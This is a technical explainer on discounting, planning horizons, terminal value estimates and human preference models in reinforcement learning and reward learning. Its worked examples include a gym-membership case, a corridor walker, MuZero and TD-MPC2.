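Jiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random behaviour. The best guidance factor could be lower than 0.99 and tended to rise with the amount of data. In a related test, raising γ kept improving the policy's performance in the estimated environment, but its performance in the real one first improved and then got worse.

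Later work supports this account. Jiang and colleagues left open whether the number of candidate policies rises smoothly with γ or in jumps. Jumps would make γ hard to use as a control. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that the number appears to grow gradually. In the experiments of *POMRL* (2022), the best γ rises when the planner has more data or relies more on accurate prior knowledge of the environment.

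The main theorem assumes that the planner knows the rewards. Jiang and colleagues prove a second bound for a planner that also estimates the rewards, which is closer to using a learned reward. But their planner averages noisy readings of the reward itself, which are more direct evidence than human comparisons.

People may also plan over short periods because they don't trust their own predictions. Someone who ignores a distant benefit for this reason can look just like someone who doesn't care about it.

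### Discounts that change with delay

The exponential discounting used so far multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ for every extra step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider any rule that gives a reward t steps away a weight d(t) between 0 and 1, with d(0) = 1. One such rule is hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), under which the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. They cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does.

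Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. These happen on successive steps, and the person can go home for a reward of 0 before buying or before exercising. With k = 1, the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. After buying, exercise is the immediate step and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person now prefers to go home.

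The preference reverses because the ratio between the weights of neighbouring steps changes as the exercise gets closer. Exercising is worthwhile if the benefits, which come one step later, get at least 16/30 (about 53%) of the weight given to the exercise. They get two-thirds of it when viewed from the start but only half when viewed from the gym door, so exercising no longer seems worthwhile.

The same construction works for any rule in which this ratio changes with delay, because one can always choose a cost and a benefit whose ratio lies between two of the values. Exponential discounting is the only rule that keeps the ratio constant, and so the only one that never produces these reversals. Skalse and Abate credit the proof to the economist Robert Strotz (1955) and to Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter (2014). A discount that depends on the state, as in the cliff walk, still allows consistent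 plans because the discount doesn't depend on when the agent makes them.

When preferences change over time, it is no longer clear what the best policy is. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A resolute agent follows the plan that looked best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step and assumes it will stick to it. It buys the membership and goes home.
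- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices. It goes home without buying.

With exponential discounting, all three agents behave optimally. With hyperbolic discounting, the naïve agent gets the worst result in this example because it pays for a membership it never uses. A controller that replans after every action, as in model predictive control, would behave like the naïve agent if its designer gave it hyperbolic weights.

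Hyperbolic weights can also arise when a patient person doesn't know the probability γ that a process will continue at each step and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The average of γ^t over that range is 1/(1 + t), which matches the weights in the gym example. But once the process has continued for one step, this person raises their estimate of the chance that it will continue for the next from 1/2 to 2/3. Exercise followed by its benefits is then worth −16 + 20 = 4, so they carry out the plan. They make the same initial choice as the impatient person, so only their later behaviour distinguishes the two.

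### Inferring rewards with the wrong discount

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from how an agent behaves. Most methods require the researcher to assume a discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2023) observe in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers typically choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it is often hard to establish afterwards which factor the observed agent used.

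Someone who passes up the reward after 1 step for the larger reward after 50 must value the later one at least γ^(−49) times as much. That is about 1.6 times if γ = 0.99, and about 175 times if γ = 0.9. If the person's true factor is 0.99 and they value the later reward ten times as much, they will wait, but an observer who assumes 0.9 will infer that they value it at least 175 times as much.

The mistake may go unnoticed at first, because an agent that uses the inferred rewards with the same wrong γ will wait, as the person did. But if both rewards become available at the next step, the agent will choose one unit of the later kind over 100 units of the earlier kind, whereas the person would take the 100.

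Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this problem. A program that uses any γ other than the person's has no guarantee of learning a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even with enough data to reveal the person's policy exactly. They assume a finite environment in which actions affect what happens next, and that potential-based shaping doesn't change the person's policy. Such shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. The additions cancel along a trajectory, except for a term that depends only on where it starts. Shaping leaves the policy unchanged in all the standard models of behaviour, including optimal choice and Boltzmann rationality, a noisy version in which better actions are more likely.

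The cancellation works only when the shaping and the agent use the same discount. If the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂, each step into a state s′ keeps an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s′)

Behaviour under γ₁ does not constrain Φ, so Φ can be arbitrarily large. If Φ is 1,000 at one state and the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, the agent gets a spurious reward of 10 every time it enters that state.

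*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee that the learned reward ranks policies in a similar way to the true one, as Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that for any error in γ, however small, there are cases in which no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, although geometrically a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.

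By contrast, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality can get the amount of noise in a person's choices wrong and still recover the correct ranking of policies. The discount is also hard to measure. Skalse and Abate note that studies of how people discount the future produce a fairly wide range of estimates.

These worst-case results show that the program would perform very badly under some rewards, but not that the true reward is likely to be one of them. They also depend on allowing almost any reward. If the designer knows that only one transition has a nonzero reward, for example, the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Restricting the rewards is a reasonable defence, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward.

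Modelling people's inconsistency directly might work better. In the gym example, someone buys a membership and then goes home. No exponential discount explains this with the true rewards, because buying and leaving gives −1 and leaving immediately gives 0. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would have to call it a mistake or conclude that the person enjoys owning memberships. A model of a naïve hyperbolic discounter explains it with the true rewards.

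*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two attempts at this kind of modelling. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, analyses how to infer rewards from agents whose discounting is approximately hyperbolic. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested a range of models from behavioural psychology. They confirmed that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and found that more accurate models can reduce these errors.

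Even a perfect model of the person's discounting may leave the reward too uncertain to rank policies. A person's choices in a state reveal how the actions available there compare, but they leave one unknown number for each state. These numbers don't affect the ranking of policies under exponential discounting with the right γ, but they can when the agent discounts differently from the person.

Skalse and Abate (2025) make this precise for resolute, naïve and sophisticated agents with Boltzmann noise, in finite environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the person discounts by d(t) and the AI system will use an exponential factor γ. Unless d(1) = γ, every reward has an alternative that produces the same human behaviour but different optimal policies for the AI system. This holds in every such environment where actions affect the chance of reaching some non-terminal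 state. With the gym weights, d(1) is 1/2, so only γ = 0.5 could avoid the problem. Even then, the two discount rules differ at longer delays, and the problem remains in some environments.

Even with an exact model of how someone discounts and unlimited observations of their behavior, a program might therefore still be unable to work out what a consistent planner with the same rewards would do. To act on the person's more patient preferences, it would need other evidence about the rewards.

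Comparisons of clips can supply some of this evidence because the researcher controls the delays. If a person is indifferent between one delivery now and two deliveries 69 steps later, and values each delivery equally, their γ is about 0.99 whatever a delivery is worth to them. The researcher can then add the same delay to both options. If the person's preference changes, their discounting isn't exponential. Neither test separates impatience from a belief that the process might stop, so the researcher should tell people how likely the process is to stop.

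### Discounting in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token (a word or part of a word) usually counts as one action. The reward often comes only at the end, when a program or another model scores the complete response. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and researchers rarely explore other values. Responses have a limited length, so the return is finite without discounting. With γ = 1, a correct answer gets the same return whether it is 100 tokens long or 10,000.

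A γ below 1 would favor short responses. With γ = 0.999, a reward after 1,000 tokens keeps 37% of its value, and one after 10,000 tokens keeps about 0.005%. Setting γ = 1 therefore mainly prevents training from penalizing length, and has little to do with how patient people are.

Another reason is the popularity of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Unlike older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), it has no value function, and it normally uses no discount. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), which compares the two on classical control tasks, treats γ = 0.99 as standard for PPO and γ = 1 as standard for GRPO. Switching PPO's γ between 0.99 and 1 made little difference on most tasks, although 0.99 worked better for a simulated running robot.

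Some researchers have begun to use γ below 1 to shorten the long chains of reasoning that models write before they answer. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful responses take L steps on average, its discounted return is approximately

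p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

when γ is close to 1. Each extra token costs a fraction 1 − γ of the reward.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest achievable success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses. The proof that such a policy exists assumes a finite set of policies, and how close to 1 γ must be for it to be optimal depends on the task. Suppose one policy answers 90% of questions correctly using 1,000 tokens, and another answers 80% correctly using 200. The more accurate policy has the higher return only if γ exceeds about 0.99985. Even at γ = 0.999, the policy with shorter responses has a return of 0.66, compared with 0.33 for the more accurate one.

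Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for correctness, and based the discount only on the number of reasoning tokens, so that the model had no incentive to cut the formatting or the final answer. They report substantially shorter responses on several mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy matching that of undiscounted training. They also sampled more responses per question in the discounted runs to equalize the total number of tokens, so the two methods didn't learn from the same number of attempts.

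*GEM* (2025) applies a discount across the turns of a conversation. In one task, a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ, the model used fewer turns and came closer to the efficient strategy of halving the range each time. *GEM* describes the incentive to finish sooner that comes from γ < 1 as incompatible with GRPO, so it used a different algorithm. Researchers using GRPO have limited the number of turns instead.

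Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for the whole response by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, before GRPO compares the responses. *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that this makes the size of the training signal depend on the absolute length of the responses, so questions that need long answers and questions that need short ones affect the model by different amounts. GRPO-LEAD avoids this by measuring each response's length relative to the others in its group. *Learning When to Think* keeps the γ^K form but gives each mode of reasoning its own base reward and its own discount, so how much an extra token reduces the reward depends on the mode the model has chosen.

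## Setting the horizon and the value of the last state

Once γ is fixed, the designer decides how many steps to score individually and what value to give the state where the scoring stops. For a clip shown to a person, the number of steps is the length of the clip, but a planner's designer can choose it, and work on planning usually writes it as H. Each extra step takes more computation and relies on one more prediction, so whether it is worth adding depends on how accurate V is.

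### An exact terminal value and none at all

If V gives the exact optimal value of every state, the horizon doesn't affect which plan is best. In the five-cell corridor from the first section, walking right from cell 1 scores 5.39 whether the planner looks one, two or three steps ahead. A two-step planner uses the estimate of 9 for cell 3, while a three-step planner uses the reward of 9 for the third step. The scores agree because a state's optimal value equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state for the best action, and extending the horizon by one step only replaces that value with this sum.

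This requires a planner that predicts the environment correctly and searches every plan. If chance affects the outcome, the plan must also let later actions depend on what has happened. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which studies planning with a learned terminal value, notes that a fixed sequence of actions does just as well only when the environment is deterministic.

Leaving out V is the same as setting it to zero, so the planner ignores any reward after the horizon. The table gives the scores of all two-step plans from cell 1.

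| Plan | Last cell | Score without V | Score with exact V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 3 | −1.9 | 5.39 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1.9 | 2.47 |
| Left, right | 1 | −1.9 | 2.47 |
| Left, left | 0 | −1.9 | 1.22 |

Without V, all four plans score the same, and the planner would need a third step to detect the prize. With V, it goes right twice. V doesn't have to be exact, because if the other values are correct, the plan changes only when V overrates cell 1 by more than 3.61, the difference between 9 and 5.39.

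Experiments on simulated robots show the same weakness. In *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) compared planners with the same horizon, and the one without a terminal value performed poorly. In a simulation of a radio-controlled car, only the planners with a terminal value learned to drift around a circle, because the benefit of drifting comes after the horizon ends. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid had to stand up from the floor. With a short horizon and no learned value, it quickly sat up but got no further, while with a learned value it consistently stood up.

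### Errors in the value and errors in the model

Let ε_V be the largest error of V in any state, measured against the optimal value. The last state has weight γ^H, so this error changes the score of a plan by at most γ^H ε_V. The planner might overrate a bad plan by this much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so its first action can be up to 2γ^H ε_V worse than the best one. A planner that replans after every step can repeat the mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted mistakes gives

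loss ≤ 2γ^H ε_V / (1 − γ)

where the loss is how far the planner's return falls short of the optimal return. The formula assumes a perfect model of the environment. If ε_V is zero, so is the loss, whatever the horizon.

Both *Plan Online, Learn Offline* and Sikchi and colleagues state a smaller limit, with 1 − γ^H in place of 1 − γ. This limit is correct for a planner that carries out all H actions before planning again, because such a planner makes at most one such mistake every H steps. The limit can fail for a planner that replans after every step.

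The corridor provides a counterexample. Suppose V is 6.25 for cell 1, which is 0.86 too high, and 6.24 for cell 2, which is 0.86 too low. A two-step planner in cell 0 then chooses a plan that ends in cell 1. To be there after exactly two steps, the walker must step left against the wall, which leaves it in cell 0, and then step right. The planner carries out the first step, replans from the same cell and gets the same plan. The walker therefore stays in cell 0 forever, with a return of −10 instead of 3.85. The loss is 13.85, just below the bound of 13.93 from the formula with 1 − γ and well above the bound of 7.33 from the formula with 1 − γ^H.

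The two limits differ greatly at realistic settings. With γ = 0.99, a planner that looks one step ahead can lose up to 198 ε_V. For three steps of lookahead, the smaller limit would be 65 ε_V, but the correct limit for a planner that keeps replanning is 194 ε_V. A short lookahead therefore barely reduces the worst-case loss from errors in V when γ is close to 1. When it succeeds in experiments, the errors in V must be less harmful than the worst case.

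A longer horizon also relies more on the model. Let ε_m be the largest error in the probability that the model assigns to any set of next states, and suppose that values lie between 0 and V_max. One wrong prediction can change the expected value of the next state by up to ε_m V_max. Adding the discounted errors over H steps gives (1 − γ^H) ε_M, where ε_M = γ ε_m V_max / (1 − γ). With both kinds of error, the limit becomes

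loss ≤ 2 [γ^H ε_V + (1 − γ^H) ε_M] / (1 − γ)

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the two errors, and a longer horizon moves weight from the value error to the model error. A longer horizon therefore lowers the limit if ε_V is larger than ε_M and raises it otherwise. If γ = 0.9, V_max = 10 and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.001, ε_M is 0.09. The table compares a poor value function with a good one.

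| Horizon | Maximum loss, ε_V = 0.3 | Maximum loss, ε_V = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Discounting limits the effect of model errors, which can otherwise grow with the square of the number of steps. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves that in an undiscounted problem of N steps, an error of ε in each prediction can change values by up to N(N − 1)/2 times ε, which is 45ε for ten steps and 4,950ε for a hundred.

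If the model is equally reliable at every depth, as in the formula, the best horizon is always either the shortest or the longest. In practice, small errors can lead a learned model into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are worse. A search with a fixed budget also covers a smaller share of the possible plans as the plans get longer. For these reasons, an intermediate horizon is often best, and the designer usually has to find it by experiment.

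Sikchi and colleagues expect the value function to be the weaker part when data are scarce. They tested this on simulated locomotion using only fixed datasets, adding a few steps of planning at test time to value functions from two existing algorithms. Average scores rose by about 16% for one algorithm and 29% for the other.

### How a program learns V

A program can learn V by moving its estimate for a state towards a target, such as the n-step return described in the first section. The kind of error in the target depends on how many rewards it includes.

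The full return, which includes every reward until the task ends, is correct on average for the policy that produced the data. But it can vary a lot, because it includes the effects of all the random events in the trajectory.

A temporal-difference update uses the one-step target, r + γV(s′). This target varies less than the full return because it depends on only one random step, but if the estimate for the next state is wrong, the target is wrong too. Targets that include more reward terms before the value estimate fall between the two.

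A walker who steps left or right at random in the corridor illustrates the trade-off. For this walker, cell 1 is worth −3.62. The middle column of the table gives the standard deviation of each target once all the estimates are correct. The last column gives the average error at the start of learning, if every estimate is zero.

| Target for cell 1 | Standard deviation | Average error at the start |
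|---|---|---|
| One reward plus estimate | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Two rewards plus estimate | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Full return | 5.1 | 0 |

Temporal-difference updates eventually remove the initial error in the value estimates if each state has its own entry and the step sizes are suitable. A neural network can keep some of its error, because errors in its own estimates feed into its targets. Many algorithms average the n-step targets for different values of n instead of choosing one, and give less weight to targets with larger n.

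Long targets have another drawback when the program reuses old experience. The rewards in the target come from actions that an earlier policy chose, so they partly measure how well that policy performed. A one-step target avoids this by starting from a given action and using an estimate of the current policy's value for everything afterwards.

A planner can also compute the targets. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, the program searches for the best N-step plan from a state and uses that plan's score, including the terminal value, as the new target. In a small environment with a perfect model, one round of these updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ^N. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for a one-step search and about 0.72 for a 32-step search. However, each target requires a separate search.

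If the reward is also learned, its errors accumulate in V. For example, when γ = 0.99, a reward that is 0.01 too high in a region where the agent can stay forever adds 1 to that region's value.

### Time limits and true endings

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start another, so that the agent experiences a wider range of situations. An episode can also stop because the task is over, for example when a robot falls. The two cases need different targets, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the task is over, the target for the last step is r. If the time limit stopped an episode that would otherwise have continued, the target is r + γV(s′).

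Treating a time limit as a true ending lowers the value estimates. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step and could continue forever, so with γ = 0.99 its value is 100. Training stops every episode after 200 steps, and the state doesn't indicate how much time is left. If the program uses r alone as the target at each cutoff, one target in 200 leaves out the future, and the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67. The opposite mistake is to add V after a true ending, such as a fall, which credits the robot with rewards it can no longer earn.

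Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop in episodes of a few hundred steps. When they added the estimated value of the last state at each time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another test, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target at most, yet the agent trained with the added value did far better than the standard one when tested for 1,000 steps.

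When the time limit is part of the task, the value depends on the time left, so the state has to include it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay in place for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap, where it gets −1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn if it doesn't know when that is. When they included the time left in the hopping robot's input, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the limit, because this increased the distance it covered. This makes sense in a race, but not if the robot has to keep going.

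The end of a clip in a human comparison is usually like a time limit, because the researcher cut the recording there and the robot could have continued. It is a true ending only if the task is complete or the robot is broken beyond repair.

The same distinction applies when a language model reaches a length limit before it finishes an answer. If users will face the same limit, the response has failed and a reward of zero is correct. If the limit exists only to save computation during training, zero is too low for a promising unfinished response. The developer could estimate its value by sampling several continuations from the cutoff. If six out of ten continuations reach the right answer, the estimated value is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.15. GRPO, the algorithm described in the previous section, has no value function, so it can't provide this estimate by itself.

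### Two systems that combine rewards with a terminal value

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Unlike AlphaZero, it learned without access to the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that doesn't have to resemble the screen or board. A second network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts a reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts a value and a policy from each hidden state.

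MuZero chooses its moves with a tree search that adds one new state in each simulation. It scores the path to that state with the trajectory score U(h), the sum of the discounted predicted rewards and the discounted predicted value of the last state. It averages these scores for each action along the path, and later simulations favour actions with higher averages. The search therefore extends promising lines of play further, so the horizon varies from path to path.

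MuZero learns V differently depending on the game. In board games, where the only reward comes at the end, it uses γ = 1 and trains V on the final outcome. An Atari game can last 108,000 frames, so for Atari it uses γ = 0.997 and trains V on the discounted sum of ten rewards and a value estimate from its search. The estimate has a weight of 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, so most of the future return still comes from it.

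MuZero's results also show how the model limits the benefit of planning. In Go, MuZero played as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with a perfect one, even when each search lasted about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate.

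*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) also plans with learned hidden states and applies the same form to continuous control, where an action is a list of numbers such as the forces at a robot's joints. At every step, it samples 512 sequences of three actions, including 24 from a learned policy. It scores each sequence by the three predicted rewards and the predicted value of the state they lead to, then shifts its sampling towards the sequences that score best. After six or more rounds, it carries out the first action and plans again.

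In TD-MPC2, the discount factor γ depends on the expected episode length. Hansen and colleagues set the effective horizon to a fifth of that length and keep γ between 0.95 and 0.995, so an episode of 500 steps gives γ = 0.99. If the rewards are steady, the three predicted rewards then make up only about 3% of the score, and the terminal value V makes up the rest. TD-MPC2 therefore depends heavily on V, even though it plans at every step.

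Overestimation is a particular risk because the policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to favour those whose estimates are too high. TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target. In a separate test on 80 tasks with fixed data, Hansen and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from a plan's score when the five networks disagreed. A moderate penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but one ten times larger lowered it to 44.1.

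Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 with the same settings on 104 tasks and found that it generally outperformed earlier methods. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

### Whose future the value describes

V depends on who will act after the last state, so changing that assumption can change which plan is best. Suppose one plan ends on a narrow ledge, where the right next move gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives a reward of −20. Another ends on safe ground, which is worth 6 whoever acts next. The ledge is worth 10 if an expert acts next, but −5 if the next move is picked at random. The first plan is therefore better only if an expert will be in control when it ends.

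The limits on loss above compare V with the value of optimal behaviour, but learning algorithms usually estimate the value of the current policy, which can still be useful. With a perfect model, a planner that uses the exact value of any policy will do at least as well as that policy, because it can always choose what the policy would do. In the corridor, even the random walker's values produce the right plan from cell 1. They are too low by as much as 9, but they rank the cells correctly.

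The quality of the policy matters more in harder tasks. Sikchi and colleagues found that a terminal value estimated for the average behaviour in the agent's past data performed poorly compared with one estimated for a policy that the algorithm kept improving.

A planner creates a further mismatch because its actions differ from those of the policy whose value it uses. In TD-MPC2, V estimates the learned policy's value, but the planner chooses the actions and collects the data. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the predicted values with the returns the learned policy earned over 100 episodes. The predictions were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot and 231% too high for a simulated dog. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746% too high on one task and 2,159% too high on another.

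Lin and colleagues attribute this to states that the learned policy would visit but the planner avoids. If V is too high for such a state, the agent rarely collects the experience that would correct the error. An agent that followed the learned policy would visit the state, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. With a planner in control, the error can persist and spread to the estimates for earlier states.

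To bring the planner and the policy closer together, Sikchi and colleagues keep the planner's actions close to the policy's. Lin and colleagues instead train the policy to stay close to the planner's past actions, arguing that restricting the planner would make it explore less. Their change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and they report large improvements over TD-MPC2, especially on the humanoid tasks.

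If the planner will remain in control after the last state, the most accurate V would estimate the reward from the planner's own future behaviour. But that behaviour depends on V, so the designer can't calculate either one first and has to improve them in turns. When a person judges a clip, they imagine what happens next, and the agent they imagine may be more or less capable than the real one.

### What makes a value function correct

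A value function doesn't have to resemble the reward, as the chess example in the first section showed. If a designer used the current reward as the terminal value, a robot that earns 1 per step but is about to run out of power would score higher than one that earns nothing while it charges.

For optimal behaviour, V is correct if it satisfies the Bellman equation in every state:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

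The expectation is over the next states that action a might lead to. For a fixed policy, an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum. The equation contains a reward, a discount factor and a model of the environment, so V can only be correct relative to all three. It can be exactly right for the given reward and model even if nobody wants what the reward measures or the model doesn't match the real environment.

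This also means that we can infer very little about the reward from V alone, because almost any V is correct for some reward. We can construct such a reward by choosing one action in each state, setting its reward to V(s) − γE[V(s′)], and giving every other action a reward low enough that it isn't better, so that the equation holds in every state.

The person who wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a step left from cell 0 leads to the prize, assigns values of 9, 7.1, 7.1 and 9 to cells 0 to 3. The same values are correct for someone with true beliefs who likes cell 0, if we change only the reward for stepping against the wall there, from −1 to 0.9. Staying in cell 0 forever is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and the Bellman equation holds in every cell. Even with a complete list of one person's values, we therefore can't distinguish this false belief from an unusual preference.

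Restricting the reward makes V easier to check. In chess, all rewards before the end of the game are zero. If V rates a position at 0.9 for the player to move, but rates every position they can move to at 0.2 or less for them, at least one of these ratings must be wrong. With an unrestricted reward, a reward of 0.7 for the move could explain the difference.

When the reward is known, the designer can measure how much the two sides of the Bellman equation differ. However, a small difference at each step can add up to an error in V up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.1 could add up to an error of 10, so it also helps to compare V with the returns that a policy actually earns, as Lin and colleagues did.

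Neither check is enough if it covers only typical states. Training usually reduces the average error over the states in the data, but the bounds on a planner's loss depend on the largest error. A single overrated state among a million has almost no effect on the average, yet a planner that can reach it may choose it over the others.

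## Choosing a model of how people compare segments

With a discount factor and a terminal value, a designer can score any clip, but a program that learns the reward from people's comparisons also needs a choice model. Most researchers use the logistic rule from the first section but disagree about which score to put into it. The main candidates are partial return, regret and bootstrapped return. If people judge clips by one of these and the program assumes another, the program can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited comparisons.

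### Three scores for the same clip

Most work has followed Christiano and colleagues in using partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. Marklund and Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return. With discounting, the three scores are:

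| Model | Score of a clip with T steps |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) |
| Regret | −Σ γ^t [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)] |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) + γ^T V(s_T) |

V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The regret score has a minus sign because less regret is better. Marklund and Van Roy call this negated regret the cumulative advantage.

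Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is about to hit a brick wall when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape carries a penalty during the clip, so partial return ranks the clip of the imminent crash higher. Regret and bootstrapped return both rank the escape higher.

Regret and bootstrapped return are closely related. If every action has a certain outcome, then Q\*(s_t, a_t) equals r(s_t, a_t) + γV\*(s_{t+1}), so the regret of one step is

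V\*(s_t) − r(s_t, a_t) − γV\*(s_{t+1})

When we add up the discounted regrets, the value subtracted at each step cancels the value added at the next. Only the first and last values remain:

regret(h) = V\*(s_0) − [Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) + γ^T V\*(s_T)]

The expression in brackets is the bootstrapped return with optimal values. If two clips start in the same state, V\*(s_0) cancels from the comparison and the two models predict the same choices. In the five-cell corridor, the clips 1, 2, 3 and 1, 0, 1 have bootstrapped returns of 5.39 and 2.47. Cell 1 has an optimal value of 5.39, so their regrets are 0 and 2.92, and the clips differ by 2.92 under both models.

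The predictions can differ when the clips start in different states. Suppose one clip shows a step from cell 3 back to cell 2, and another shows a step from cell 0 to cell 1. Both steps have a reward of −1, so the clips tie under partial return. The bootstrapped return is 5.39 for the first clip and 3.85 for the second, so under that model a person picks the first clip about 82% of the time. The regret is 3.61 for the first clip and 0 for the second, so under the regret model a person picks the second clip about 97% of the time.

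The models also differ in whether luck affects a segment's score. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or −10 with equal chances, and refusing it pays 0. The gamble averages 0.5, so taking it has zero regret whether the person wins or loses, and refusing it has a regret of 0.5. Partial return and bootstrapped return score what happened in the segment, so a refusal ranks above a gamble that lost. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

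### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it are always enough to recover a reward and a discount factor with the same optimal policies as the true ones. The comparisons must include every pair of clips of a given length.

The regret model is provably identifiable. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward must rank all clips by regret in the same order as the person does. The top-ranked clips have zero regret, the minimum, and contain only optimal actions. Together they include every optimal action in every state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not people's choices are noisy, but it assumes that the program has a correct model of the environment and that the person judges regret correctly. It doesn't establish whether the learned reward ranks suboptimal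 policies correctly.

Partial return can fail this test when people choose without noise. In the gamble above, taking the risk is best if a win pays 11 but not if it pays 9. Either way, a noiseless person ranks a win above a refusal and a refusal above a loss, so their choices don't show which payment is correct. Logistic noise would make the two payments distinguishable in principle, because the person would pick a refusal over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win pays 11, and once in 8,000 if it pays 9. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely so heavily on the exact pattern of people's errors.

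The bootstrapped return has the same weakness if people can take the gamble only once. Marklund and Van Roy point out that long trajectories can substitute for lotteries. If the gamble repeats, a clip with ten wins and ten losses totals 10 when a win is worth 11 and −10 when it is worth 9. Comparing that clip with one of twenty refusals therefore shows which value is correct.

Partial return can also fail in tasks that end at different times, even when people choose with noise. Suppose we add 3 to every reward in the corridor. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But an ordinary step now earns 2, so walking back and forth forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while finishing from cell 3 earns only 12. The best policy under the new reward therefore never reaches the prize. Knox and colleagues fix the reward at zero after the task ends and include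 clips that finish early. The constant also cancels when equal-length clips are compared by bootstrapped return, so a designer who uses that model for a task with an end needs a similar remedy.

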